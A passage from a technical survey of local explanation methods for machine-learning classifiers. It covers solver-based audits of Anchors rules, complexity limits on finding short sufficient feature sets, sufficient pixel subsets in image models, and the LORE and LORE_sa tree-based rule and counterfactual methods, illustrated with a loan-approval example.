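For the first lender and the applicant with all four features, freeing residence (L) changes nothing. Freeing D is also safe while J and S are fixed. Freeing S as well would allow a counterexample, an applicant with a job, debt and no savings, so S has to stay, and so does J. The result is "has a job and has savings". If the procedure had tried S before D, it would have returned "has a job and has no debt". One pass is enough because freeing more features only adds inputs, so a counterexample found early remains one later. An instance with n features therefore takes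 n solver calls, though each may be slow. Finding a cardinality-minimal explanation is harder and can take exponentially many steps.

All this requires the model's full structure, so the method doesn't work on a black box, but it can serve as an independent check on methods that do.

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) uses a solver to check anchors for boosted trees. Each path through a tree becomes a constraint of the form "if these conditions hold, the tree contributes this score". Further constraints add up the scores for each class, and the solver searches for an input that satisfies the anchor but for which another class scores highest.

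In one small example, a model sorts animals into seven classes, using one tree per class with a single test in each. The model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explained this with "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad in the same dataset also satisfies that rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The conditions on hair and teeth are also superfluous, because none of the trees tests for them. A rule that does guarantee this prediction is "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail". Each condition keeps the score of one rival class low (feathers would favour "bird", and the lack of a tail "amphibian"), so "reptile" scores highest whatever the other features are.

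### How many anchors have exceptions

The full audit covered five datasets: the census, loan and re-arrest tables that Ribeiro and colleagues had used, plus compas (criminal defendants) and german (credit risk). Ignatiev and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model on each dataset, with 50 trees of depth 3 per class. They used Anchors and LIME to explain the prediction for every distinct row, turned the features LIME selected into a rule, and ran the solver on each explanation.

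| Dataset (rows) | Anchors with a counterexample (%) | Valid anchors with a superfluous condition (%) | Valid and subset-minimal anchors (%) | LIME rules with a counterexample (%) | Mean length, Anchors | Mean length, subset-minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (5,579) | 80.5 | 1.6 | 17.9 | 61.3 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| lending (4,414) | 3.0 | 0.0 | 97.0 | 24.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| recidivism (3,696) | 99.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 94.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
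| compas (778) | 84.4 | 1.7 | 13.9 | 71.9 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| german (1,000) | 99.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 85.3 | 2.2 | 9.0 |

On four of the five datasets, more than 80% of anchors had at least one exception somewhere in the input space. Lending was different, probably because the model there is so simple near most instances that one or two conditions determine the prediction.

The small numbers in the third column are weaker evidence of minimality than they seem. The audit checked for superfluous conditions only in rules without a counterexample, so it would have counted the pit viper's anchor only as incorrect. Of the adult anchors without a counterexample, about 8% had a superfluous condition. For recidivism, the share was two thirds, but there were only about 22 such rules.

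LIME's lower failure rates on four datasets don't show that it is the better method. LIME's user must choose how many features it returns, and the experimenters set this number to the length of a subset-minimal explanation they had already computed. Anchors had to determine the length itself. Its rules were usually shorter than that explanation, and a rule with fewer conditions can have more exceptions.

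A single counterexample also doesn't refute an anchor. In the example with skewed probabilities, "has a job" would fail this audit even though it is right 96% of the time, consistent with its stated precision. The solver checks every combination of feature values, including ones that may never occur in a real person. So the audit shows that an anchor is not a guarantee, but it doesn't measure how often the rules fail.

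### How often the exceptions occur

Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues measured that frequency in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*. They used small binarized neural networks (about 25 neurons per layer), whose weights and activations are all either −1 or 1, because such a network translates exactly into a logical formula. A model counter estimates how many inputs satisfy a formula without listing them. An anchor's precision is the ratio of two such counts.

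They computed anchors for 300 random test inputs from each of three datasets, with τ set to 0.95. Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99. The counted precision differed from the reported figure by an average of 0.34 for adult, 0.25 for recidivism and 0.13 for lending, mostly because the reported figure was too high. They then counted only inputs that differed from the instance in at most half of the features outside the rule. The gaps shrank to 0.20, 0.21 and 0.08, so the rules are more reliable near the instance, but their precision there is still well below the reported figure.

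The counter and Anchors measure precision under different distributions, so their disagreement does not show that the sampling in Anchors is inaccurate. The counter gives equal weight to every combination of values, while Anchors copies the features outside the rule from real rows, where some values are much more common than others. The loan example reproduces the effect with no sampling error, since "has a job" has a precision of 0.96 under the skewed probabilities and 0.75 under coin tosses. Both figures are correct for their own distribution. Readers therefore learn little from a precision reported without its distribution, and an anchor's precision may not carry over to a population with a different mix of cases.

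The choice of distribution may not fully explain Anchors' failures. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) compared Anchors with exact methods on decision trees, using both the data's own distribution and a uniform one. It reports that the anchors were neither precise nor short under either distribution. They often included features that the tree doesn't test on the instance's path from root to leaf, even though the conditions on that path are always sufficient.

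### Why short sufficient sets are hard to find

Would a better search algorithm solve the problem? In general, no fast algorithm can. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, study models with yes/no inputs. They call a set of features S δ-relevant for the instance x if

P(f(y) = f(x) | y_S = x_S) ≥ δ,

where the features of y outside S are independent coin tosses. This probability is the rule's precision, and abductive explanations are the special case δ = 1, as *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs* (2022) notes.

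Wäldchen and colleagues prove that for any δ in [1/2, 1), deciding whether an instance has a δ-relevant set of at most k features is NP^PP-complete. The NP part comes from the huge number of candidate sets, and the PP part comes from counting, for each set, the inputs on which the prediction stays the same.

Sampling handles most of the counting. It is difficult only when the true precision is extremely close to δ, and few users would care whether a rule's precision is 0.9499 or 0.9501. The counting becomes easy if an algorithm only has to separate sets with precision of at least δ from those with at most δ − γ, for some margin γ. Anchors uses a similar tolerance.

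Even then, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, for any α > 0. Returning all d features already guarantees a factor of d, so in the worst case no fast method can guarantee a much better result than this useless answer. The theorem covers arbitrary logical circuits, though, and small sets may be far easier to find for a real loan model.

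Blanc and colleagues get around the theorem by requiring their algorithm to succeed only on most instances, and by comparing the length of its answer with the average for the model instead of the shortest for that instance. Let C(f) be the average size, over all instances, of the smallest set that is sufficient without exceptions. With probability 1 − δ over a random instance (δ here is a failure rate), the algorithm returns a set with precision of at least 1 − ε. The set's size is at most polynomial in C(f), 1/ε and 1/δ, and doesn't depend on the total number of features. The number of queries is also polynomial, and the model can be a black box.

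Like Anchors, the algorithm adds one feature at a time, but it doesn't pick the one that raises precision most. That criterion fails on a model that outputs "yes" if exactly one of two features, A and B, is present. If only A is fixed, the output still depends on B, so the precision is 1/2, the same as after fixing any irrelevant feature. A greedy search may therefore add all d − 2 irrelevant features before A and B. Blanc and colleagues note that beam search fails on similar examples.

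Their own criterion is noise sensitivity, the probability that the prediction changes when each feature is redrawn at random with a small probability p. With p = 0.1, each feature flips with probability 0.05. The prediction changes if exactly one of A and B flips, which happens with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. Fixing A lowers this to 0.05, while fixing an irrelevant feature leaves it at 0.095. The algorithm therefore picks A or B first, then the other.

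The guarantee covers only yes/no features that are perturbed by coin toss, which Blanc and colleagues name as its main limitation. The bound on rule size is also very loose. If one follows the steps of their proof, the permitted size grows with the sixth power of C(f) and at least the 27th power of 1/ε and 1/δ. For C(f) = 2 and ε = δ = 0.1, that is far more than the number of features in any real table. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the criterion returns rules short enough to read, though it might still work well in practice.

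Another way to make the problem easier is to look for a subset-minimal set instead of the smallest one. For exact explanations, one pass of the deletion procedure finds such a set. This doesn't work with probabilities, because adding a condition can lower the precision. Suppose an applicant has a job, no savings and no debt, and S and D each hold with probability 0.8 and J with probability 0.5. The deletion procedure drops L, then tries to drop "no debt" but keeps it, because "has a job and no savings" has a precision of only 0.8. It then drops "no savings" and returns "has a job and no debt". This rule is not minimal, because "has a job" alone has a precision of 0.96.

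*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that subset-minimal relevant sets can be computed in polynomial time for decision trees if the definition of a relevant set is relaxed. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) tested binarized networks that tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. Exact explanations averaged 19 to 30 pixels, depending on the pair, while explanations with a precision of at least 0.99 averaged 9 to 13. Allowing up to 1% exceptions shortened the explanations by between a third and two thirds, but the shorter ones took roughly 60 to 680 times as long to compute.

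### Which words an anchor contains

For some text classifiers, what Anchors will return can be predicted mathematically. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, analyse an idealised version that examines every possible set of words, finds those with a precision of at least 0.95, keeps the shortest, and returns the most precise of these. Like the official program by default, it perturbs a document by giving each word outside the rule a 50% chance of being replaced by a placeholder that the model doesn't know. The classifier uses TF-IDF, which ignores word order and represents a document by how often each word occurs, multiplied by a weight that is larger for rarer words.

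Anchors sometimes includes a word in its rule that has no effect on the model's prediction. It estimates precision from a sample, so an irrelevant word can look useful by chance. The idealised version of Anchors never includes such a word.

An anchor can count as sufficient while omitting a condition that the model requires, if the perturbations rarely violate that condition. This happened in the loan example, and repeated words can also cause it. Suppose a model classifies a review as positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor correctly consists of those two words. If the review contains "very" m times and only "good" is held fixed, at least one "very" survives the perturbation with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, which is 0.938 for four occurrences and 0.969 for five. The fifth "very" therefore makes "good" an anchor on its own, and "very" disappears from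 the explanation, although the model still requires it. Lopardo and colleagues ran the official program 100 times on each version and saw the same switch, with some variation between runs.

Anchors are more predictable for linear classifiers. Under mild assumptions, they contain only words that push towards the prediction. Words are added in descending order of the model's coefficient multiplied by the word's rarity weight, until the precision is high enough. Lopardo and colleagues compared this predicted list with actual anchors for logistic models on three sets of reviews, measuring overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of words in either list. The average overlap was 0.69 for restaurant reviews, 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for IMDB. For reviews where the model's confidence was below 0.75, it rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59. When the model is very confident, many short rules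 reach the required precision, and the official program picks among them more or less at random.

Results were similar for neural networks, with the network's gradient used in place of the coefficients. For networks of 3, 10 and 20 layers, the average overlap was between 0.45 and 0.76 over all positive reviews, and mostly higher for the less confident predictions. Anchors for these models are unexpectedly close to saliency maps, since an anchor is roughly the top of a gradient-based ranking, cut off where the precision reaches 0.95. The experiments covered networks that take word counts as input, and extending the finding to other differentiable models is a conjecture.

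### Sufficient pixels that look like noise

A set of features can be sufficient and still make no sense to a person. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) studies sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of pixels that keep the model's confidence in a class above a threshold when a neutral value replaces all the other pixels. This condition is much weaker than the ones above because it tests a single replacement rather than all possible values or a random sample of them.

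To find a subset, the method repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal reduces the confidence least. This takes on the order of p² queries for p pixels, which is too many for large photographs. Carter and colleagues devised a faster version that ranks pixels by the gradient and masks many at once. Its subsets are still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the subsets needed for 99% confidence averaged less than 5% of the image, or about 50 scattered pixels. The networks classified images reduced to 5% of their pixels as accurately as full images, and with slightly higher confidence. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for a model's high confidence in a class based on pixels that look meaningless to people. The subsets were also specific to the network they came from. One network classified its own subsets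 with 94.8% accuracy, but a second copy, trained from a different random start, classified the same subsets with only 25.8% accuracy.

*Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* questions whether such subsets explain a model's decisions. This 2022 paper applied the gradient version to vision transformers, a different kind of image model, and searched for pixels that would support a randomly chosen label. For every random image and label it tried, it found a subset that the model assigned to that label with over 90% confidence. If a picture of a dog contains sufficient pixels for "teapot" as well as for "dog", the pixels for "dog" may not be the ones that produced the original decision.

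Carter and colleagues have evidence that the pixels carry real information. New networks trained only on the reduced images did nearly as well on reduced test images as ordinary networks do on full ones, which would be surprising if the pixels merely exploited a quirk of one model. The test isn't conclusive, because the original network chose the pixels to support its predicted class, so their positions may themselves reveal the class. The safest conclusion is that a sufficient subset shows what is enough for the model to make its prediction, not necessarily what it relied on in the full image. The same caution applies to an anchor made of image patches.

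### Can exact methods replace Anchors?

For models of moderate size, a solver can check and repair anchors fast enough to be useful. In the boosted-tree audit, Anchors took 0.1 to 0.4 seconds per explanation on average, and checking the result took 0.05 to 1.3 seconds. Turning a faulty anchor into a subset-minimal rule without exceptions took less than half a second on four datasets and 8 seconds on german. Finding a smallest rule for german took 63 seconds. The repair procedure first tries to drop features outside the anchor, to keep as much of the original rule as possible. The exact rules can be much longer, however. For german they had nine conditions on average, compared with 2.2 for Anchors, and a reader may prefer a short rule with known exceptions.

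The usual objection is that this doesn't scale. Ignatiev and colleagues accept that, and recommend their tool for small and medium-sized models. For neural networks, a verifier replaces the solver. It is a program that proves that no permitted change to the input alters the prediction. According to *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), one query establishes that a given set of features is sufficient, but finding a minimal set takes many, because the program must test the features one after another. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes the same procedure for general networks before turning to a simpler kind.

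A smallest sufficient set of features is much easier to find in a neural additive model, which has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs. The worst case for a set of free features is then the sum of their individual worst cases. One can calculate how far each feature could lower the total if it were free, then fix the features with the largest possible drops until the remaining drops together can no longer change the prediction. This method fails in an ordinary network because the features interact.

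*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) avoids the search by training the network to output a small sufficient set along with each prediction. The paper argues against computing such sets afterwards, partly because it takes a lot of computation and partly because the result depends heavily on inputs unlike the training data. Compared with the other methods tested, the trained networks produced sets that were smaller, more faithful, or both, and did so much faster, while their accuracy stayed about the same. But the sufficiency of the learned sets is tested experimentally for each model rather than proved, and the approach requires retraining the model. Someone who can only query a lender's existing model can use neither this approach nor a verifier, and has to rely on sampling, as Anchors does.

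## How does LORE get a rule and its counterfactuals from a decision tree?

LORE fits a small decision tree that imitates the black box near the instance, then extracts the explanation from the tree. Each split in the tree tests one feature, such as whether the applicant is over 25, and the results form a path that ends in a decision. The conditions on the instance's path become the rule, and paths that end in the opposite decision supply the counterfactual rules. Anchors instead builds a rule one condition at a time, testing each version against the black box, and doesn't provide counterfactual rules.

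LORE trains its decision tree on examples near the instance, each labelled with the black box's decision. Guidotti and colleagues don't assume access to the black box's training data, so LORE generates the examples itself and queries the black box for each label. It aims for equal numbers of examples with each decision, because a tree learns little about a decision boundary if almost all its examples lie on one side. The original method works only on tabular data and on black boxes with two possible decisions.

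### Two searches for neighbours

LORE finds the neighbours with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, scores each with a fitness function, and makes new candidates by recombining and randomly altering the best ones. It runs the algorithm twice, once for each decision. For an instance x, a black box b and a neighbour z, the two fitness functions are

fitness₌(z) = I[b(z) = b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]

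fitness≠(z) = I[b(z) ≠ b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x].

I[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the desired decision. The second rewards closeness to the instance, where the distance d runs from 0 to 1. The third penalises exact copies of the instance.

If h of the m features are categorical, the distance is

d(x, z) = (h/m)·SimpleMatch(x, z) + ((m − h)/m)·NormEuclid(x, z).

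SimpleMatch is the share of categorical features that differ, and NormEuclid is a normalised Euclidean distance over the numerical features. The choice of distance seems to matter little. On the German credit data, cosine distance gave the tree a fidelity of 0.976, against 0.967 for the distance above.

In the earlier example, the lender requires a job (J) and either savings (S) or no debt (D), and the applicant has all four features, including residence (L). Each feature is yes/no, so changing one adds 1/4 to the distance.

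| Features changed | Lender's decision | Same-decision fitness | Different-decision fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | approve | 1 | 0 |
| L | approve | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| S, or D | approve | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| J | refuse | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| S and D | refuse | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| J and L | refuse | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| all four | refuse | 0 | 1 |

On the different-decision function, every refused applicant scores at least 1 and every approved one scores less than 1. The closest refused applicant, who differs only in having no job, scores highest at 1.75. An applicant who has lost their savings and taken on debt is also refused, but differs in two ways and scores 1.5.

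Guidotti and colleagues generate 1,000 neighbours, so each search starts with 500 copies of the instance. In each round, the algorithm selects the fittest candidates and applies crossover to some of them, with probability 0.5. Crossover picks two parents and two features at random and swaps the parents' values for those features. A 25-year-old clerk with an income of 800 and a car, paired with a 30-year-old employer with an income of 2,000 and no car, might produce a 25-year-old employer with an income of 2,000 and a car. The algorithm then mutates some candidates, with probability 0.2, by replacing feature values with random draws from each feature's distribution in the data. All the candidates are identical in the first round, so only mutation adds variety. The search stops after ten generations, when fitness on the german data had levelled off near its optimum.

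The fitness functions don't measure how close an applicant is to a different decision. An approved applicant who has lost her savings would be refused if she also took on debt, while one with a different residence is no closer to refusal than before. Both score 0.75 on the different-decision function, so the search doesn't favor the first. It has to find refusals by chance before it can improve on them.

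The reward for closeness can also keep the neighbours too similar to the applicant being explained. Suppose both searches kept only their top scorers. The refused neighbours would then all lack a job, and each approved neighbour would have no savings, have debt or lack residence, but only one of these. A tree could separate the two groups by splitting only on the job. Its rule, "has a job, so approve", would have 100% fidelity on the sample, but if the features are independent coin tosses, the lender refuses a quarter of applicants with a job. LORE needs some neighbours who have a job, debt and no savings, and these don't get the highest fitness scores.

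### Reading the tree

LORE fits the tree to the combined sample with the black box's decisions as labels. It uses YaDT, an implementation of the standard C4.5 algorithm, which chooses the tree's questions and the thresholds for numerical features. Anchors, by contrast, needs numerical features divided into ranges beforehand.

Suppose the sample is varied enough for the tree to learn the lender's policy. It asks first about the job, then about savings, and asks about debt only if there are no savings. Its four paths are:

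- no job, so refuse
- a job and savings, so approve
- a job, no savings and no debt, so approve
- a job, no savings and debt, so refuse

The applicant with all four features follows the second path, so the rule is "has a job and savings, so approve". To find counterfactuals, LORE counts how many conditions the applicant fails to meet on each path to the opposite decision. She fails one condition on the path "no job" and two on the path "a job, no savings and debt". LORE keeps only the paths with the lowest count, so the counterfactual rule is "no job, so refuse".

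Ties are more useful in LORE than in Anchors. If an applicant has a job and debt but no savings, the tree predicts refusal, and each of the two approval paths requires one change. LORE returns both, so he learns that either having savings or having no debt would have been enough. For the applicant with all four features, though, the rule has the same gap as an anchor, since it leaves out the fact that she has no debt.

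Numerical features work in the same way. Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 whose loan application fails. The rule is that a clerk who is at most 25 and earns at most 900 is refused. Four paths in the tree lead to approval. Two require a single change, either an income above 900 or a different job, and LORE returns both. The other two require two changes, being over 25 and either having a car or earning more than 1,500, so LORE drops them.

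LORE can also turn a counterfactual rule into a counterfactual instance, a specific altered version of the input. It changes only the features that violate the rule and moves each numerical one just past its threshold. For the clerk, this gives the same person with an income slightly above 900.

The count of violated conditions doesn't reflect how large or how feasible a change is. Raising an income by 10 counts the same as doubling it. Guidotti and colleagues point out that for a 26-year-old, "at most 25" is numerically closer than "over 30", but a person cannot become younger.

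The rule is sufficient without exceptions for the tree, because every input that satisfies the conditions follows the same path. The black box may still have exceptions to the rule. The rule can also include unnecessary conditions. If the tree tested for savings before a job, an applicant with savings and no job would get the rule "has savings and has no job, so refuse", even though the lack of a job is enough by itself.

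### How well the tree imitates the black box

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on the adult (census incomes), compas (criminal defendants) and german (credit risk) datasets. The black boxes were support vector machines, random forests of 100 trees and neural networks. They compared the genetic search with four simpler ways of finding neighbours. The first took the 100 test rows nearest to the instance. The second added random inputs to these rows so that both decisions were present. The third selected a subset of this mixture, and the fourth oversampled the rarer decision in the mixture until both decisions were equally common.

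| Source of neighbours | Fidelity on the neighbours | Agreement on the instance | Agreement on neighbours covered by counterfactual rules | Agreement on counterfactual instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LORE's genetic search | 0.993 | 0.962 | 0.756 | 0.588 |
| nearest rows | 0.855 | 0.924 | 0.583 | 0.349 |
| nearest rows and random inputs | 0.904 | 0.946 | 0.712 | 0.494 |
| the mixture, after selection | 0.869 | 0.916 | 0.708 | 0.501 |
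| the mixture, balanced | 0.965 | 0.968 | 0.733 | 0.491 |

The first and third columns of figures are F1 scores, which equal 1 when the tree and the black box agree completely. The second and fourth give the share of cases in which they agree.

The fidelity of 0.993 is high, but it was measured on the same neighbours that LORE used to fit the tree. A tree usually fits its own training examples well, and each method in the table was tested on a different set of neighbours. The score therefore reflects how easily a tree can separate LORE's neighbours more than how well the tree would do on new inputs nearby.

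Balancing the mixture alone raises fidelity from 0.904 to 0.965, so much of LORE's advantage on this measure may come from having equal numbers of each decision. The balanced mixture even does slightly better than LORE on the instance itself, although Guidotti and colleagues write that LORE outperformed all the other generators. The genetic search matters more for the counterfactual instances, where balancing barely changes the score (from 0.494 to 0.491) but LORE reaches 0.588.

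In about 4% of cases, the tree gives a different decision from the black box for the instance it is supposed to explain, so the rule explains a decision the black box didn't make. This can't happen with Anchors, which starts from the black box's prediction. The disagreement may come from LORE's fitness function, which penalises copies of the instance and so tends to keep the instance itself out of the tree's training examples.

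To test whether local trees are worth fitting, Guidotti and colleagues also fitted a single global tree to the whole test set of each dataset. The local trees agreed with the black box on 94.2% of instances on compas and 92.5% on german, compared with 90.2% and 88.0% for the global tree. The gap in fidelity was much wider (0.988 against 0.571 on german), but that comparison is uneven, because each local tree has to match the black box only around one point, while the global tree has to match it everywhere. The clearest benefit of the local trees is their smaller size. On compas, they had an average depth of 4.7, while the global tree had a depth of 12 and would have produced much longer rules.

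### Counterfactuals that the black box rejects

The weakest result, in the last column of the table, is that the tree and the black box agreed on only 58.8% of counterfactual instances. An applicant who followed LORE's advice exactly would therefore often get the same decision as before, which undermines the main thing LORE adds to Anchors.

A likely reason is that LORE moves each numerical feature just past the tree's threshold, where a small error in the threshold does the most harm. If the black box requires an income of 950 and the tree has placed the boundary at 900, an applicant with 901 satisfies the tree but not the black box. If the tree has placed it at 1,000, the suggested income works but is higher than necessary. When errors in both directions are equally common, about half of such suggestions fail. The third column of figures is consistent with this explanation, because neighbours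 covered by a counterfactual rule can lie well inside its region, and agreement for them is higher, at 0.756.

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues report better figures in a 2019 journal version, *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making*, with agreement on 78% of counterfactual instances for german and 87% for compas. They leave out adult, by far the largest of the three datasets, so the higher numbers may come from the choice of data rather than a better method.

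The LORE paper also compared LORE with a method that searches for the nearest single input with a different decision. On the german dataset, LORE's counterfactual rules required 1.5 changes on average. The other method made 14.8, and the black box agreed with only 31% of its suggestions. The results were closer on compas, where the black box agreed with 80% of the other method's suggestions. The paper reconstructed that method by using its published objective as a fitness function inside LORE's genetic algorithm, and a dedicated optimiser might do better.

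One extra query to the black-box model would show whether a counterfactual instance changes the prediction, and a later version of LORE makes this check. Estimating a rule's precision, by contrast, takes many samples.

### LORE against LIME

LIME also fits a surrogate near the instance, so both methods can be tested on whether the surrogate reproduces the black box's decision for that instance. Guidotti and colleagues ran LIME with every number of features from two to ten and reported its best result.

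| Data and model | LORE agreement on the instance | LIME agreement on the instance |
|---|---|---|
| german, random forest | 0.925 | 0.880 |
| german, neural network | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| german, support vector machine | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| compas, random forest | 0.941 | 0.826 |
| compas, neural network | 0.987 | 0.902 |
| compas, support vector machine | 0.997 | 0.900 |
| adult, random forest | 0.901 | 0.824 |
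| adult, neural network | 0.918 | 0.998 |
| adult, support vector machine | 0.985 | 0.987 |

LORE is ahead in six of the nine cases, including all three random forests. A random forest's output changes in steps, which a tree can fit better than a straight line can. LIME is clearly ahead for the neural network on the adult dataset and slightly ahead in two other cases. The journal version counts the results in the same way and still concludes that LORE "definitely outperforms" LIME, which is too strong a claim for this test. The evidence for LORE is stronger on fidelity around the instance, where LORE scored higher and LIME's results varied widely. LIME's neighbours were also more scattered, and few were close to the instance.

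The preprint and the journal version report identical scores to three decimal places, but the preprint describes an 80/20 data split and a crossover probability of 0.5, while the journal version describes a 70/30 split and a crossover probability of 0.7. At least one description is probably wrong, so anyone reproducing the results would have to try both.

LORE, LIME and Anchors explain the same applicant from the german data differently. LORE's rule is that the loan exceeds 836, the applicant owns his home, there are no other debtors and his credit history is "critical account". Its counterfactuals are a loan of at most 836, or a credit history of "all paid back". LIME lists weights, such as 0.11 for a duration of at most 12 months and 0.07 for being a single man. The anchor consists of the same credit history and a duration of at most 18 months. All three methods include the credit history,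 but only LORE omits the duration.

Guidotti and colleagues consider the rule easier to understand. They interpret the 0.11 to mean that if the duration had been longer, the prediction would have shifted by 0.11 towards the other decision on average. That does take some effort to follow, but they did not test whether readers find the rule easier, and they list experiments on comprehensibility as future work.

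### Is LORE free of parameters?

Guidotti and colleagues criticise LIME for making the user choose the number of features and Anchors for requiring a precision threshold. They describe LORE as "parameter-free", which is fair in the narrow sense that the decision tree, not the user, determines the rule's length and precision.

LORE still requires a population size, a number of generations, two probabilities for the genetic algorithm, a distance function and the settings of the tree algorithm. Tests on the german dataset in the LORE paper show that the number of neighbours affects how often the tree agrees with the black box on the instance. The paper uses 1,000 neighbours as a compromise between agreement and running time. LORE also has no precision threshold, so it returns whatever rule the tree contains, even if it is imprecise, whereas Anchors searches for a rule with a stated precision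 and can warn the user when it falls short.

Users of the current software can make many of these choices themselves. PyPI's *LORE sa*, the page for the library's June 2026 release, lists three ways to generate neighbours: genetic search, random sampling, and a mixture of the two. It recommends genetic search for most purposes and describes random sampling as very fast but less faithful. Users can also set the number of neighbours and have the program search for good tree settings.

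The library reports the tree's fidelity alongside each explanation. *Get Started*, a guide from KDD Lab, which maintains the library, advises users to generate more neighbours if fidelity is below 0.7, and calls an explanation with fidelity close to 1 "highly reliable". This description is reasonable up to a point for the rule but misleading for the counterfactuals, because in the 2018 tests average fidelity was 0.993 while agreement on counterfactual instances was 0.588.

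### Five neighbourhoods and one merged tree

Two runs of LORE on the same instance can produce different rules, because each run generates different neighbours and decision trees are sensitive to small changes in their training data. LORE_sa ("stable and actionable"), which the same group published in 2022, addresses this problem and makes the counterfactuals more practical.

LORE_sa generates five neighbourhoods of 1,000 inputs each, fits a tree to each one, and merges the five trees into one. The merging algorithm combines the regions into which the trees divide the inputs, and prunes any question whose answers all lead to the same decision. A random forest also combines many trees, whose individual errors partly cancel out when they vote, but it has no single path from which to read a rule. If the merged tree and the black box give different decisions for the instance, the program starts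 again, which happened in 0.4% of cases.

LORE_sa also changes the fitness functions to compare class probabilities, when the black box reports them, instead of just decisions. A candidate that lowers the probability of approval from 0.9 to 0.6 now counts as progress towards a refusal, which fixes the problem of near misses.

To make the counterfactuals actionable, the user can specify which features must not change or may change in only one direction. Suppose a man with an income of 800 is denied a loan, and the tree would approve him if he earned more than 900 or were a woman. If the user fixes sex, only the income counterfactual remains. If the constraints rule out every path that requires one change, LORE_sa considers those that require two. On the adult dataset, fixing age, race, sex, native country and marital status raised the average number of changes from 1.3 to 2.2. Counterfactuals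 that violate the constraints can still be useful. Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a defendant whose predicted risk would fall if he were white. He can't act on this, but it could alert a judge to a biased model.

LORE_sa also queries the black box about each counterfactual instance and withholds those that don't change the decision. It can still show the counterfactual rule, so a reader who sees only the rule has less assurance that the decision would change than one who asks for an instance.

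The developers compared LORE_sa with the original LORE on ten tables and four types of black box. They used two measures of instability. The first is how much the features in the explanation change between an instance and its five nearest neighbours in the data, relative to the distance between them. The second is the largest difference between explanations over five runs on the same instance. They also tested a variant that, instead of merging the five trees, uses each tree to relabel its own neighbours, pools all the relabelled neighbours, and fits one new tree to them.

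| Measure | LORE | LORE_sa | Variant without merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity on the neighbours | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| Conditions per rule | 4.9 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Instability between similar instances | 0.123 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| Instability between runs | 0.259 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Coverage | 0.492 | 0.742 | 0.485 |
| Precision | 0.993 | 0.772 | 0.998 |

Instability between runs fell by more than half. The variant that doesn't merge the trees reduces it as much, so the gain comes mainly from using several neighbourhoods. Merging yields shorter and broader rules but apparently lowers their precision sharply, from 0.993 to 0.772. A user who wants rules with few exceptions might well prefer the variant.

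However, the precision figure is hard to reconcile with the fidelity. If a rule covers 74% of the neighbours and 23% of those are exceptions, the tree must be wrong on about 17% of all the neighbours, but a fidelity of 0.992 means it is wrong on less than 1%. Averaging over different datasets could explain some of this discrepancy, but hardly all of it. Separate results for adult, compas and german also put LORE_sa's precision between 0.96 and 1, so the drop in precision may be much smaller than the main comparison suggests.

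Another test used artificial black boxes with known explanations. The developers built 700 classifiers from rules and 700 from linear functions, with 2 to 128 features, some of them pure noise, and checked whether each explanation identified the features that mattered. LORE_sa did best with up to 16 features. With more features, it did about as well as LIME and SHAP on the rule-based classifiers and slightly worse on the linear ones. This test is stricter than fidelity, because a tree can match a black box's predictions on a sample while using the wrong features. But it checks only which features appear in the explanation, not whether the thresholds are right.

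LORE's counterfactual instances were farther from the original than those from a brute-force search (an average distance of 0.093 compared with 0.056). But they were closer to real rows in the data (0.026 compared with 0.067), so they described more plausible people.

### Images, text and recent variants

LORE_sa, like LIME, turns images and text into tables of yes/no features that record whether each image patch or word is present. The genetic search then creates neighbours by removing patches or words. For one handwritten 9, the rule required three patches to be present, and in one counterfactual, blanking one of them would change the prediction to a 4. For a message classified as coming from an atheism newsgroup, the counterfactuals were sets of words whose removal would change the prediction to the Christianity newsgroup. As with LIME, the altered images and texts can look unrealistic.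 The developers suggest generating more natural neighbours with an autoencoder, a network that compresses inputs into a short code and reconstructs them from it.

LORE_sa can also explain models that choose among more than two classes or assign several labels at once, such as several diseases for one list of symptoms. For time series, KDD Lab's wider collection of explanation tools, XAI-Lib, includes a separate explainer called LASTS, which works with short stretches of the series, called subsequences.

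Other methods have also adopted counterfactual rules from trees. Much like LORE, *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) looks for paths to the opposite decision that require the fewest changed conditions. But it starts with real training rows to which its surrogate tree assigns the opposite decision, ranks them by similarity to the instance in the model's internal representation, and returns the chosen rows along with the rules. An applicant then sees an actual case with the other decision as well as an abstract condition. This requires access to the training data, which LORE was designed not to need.

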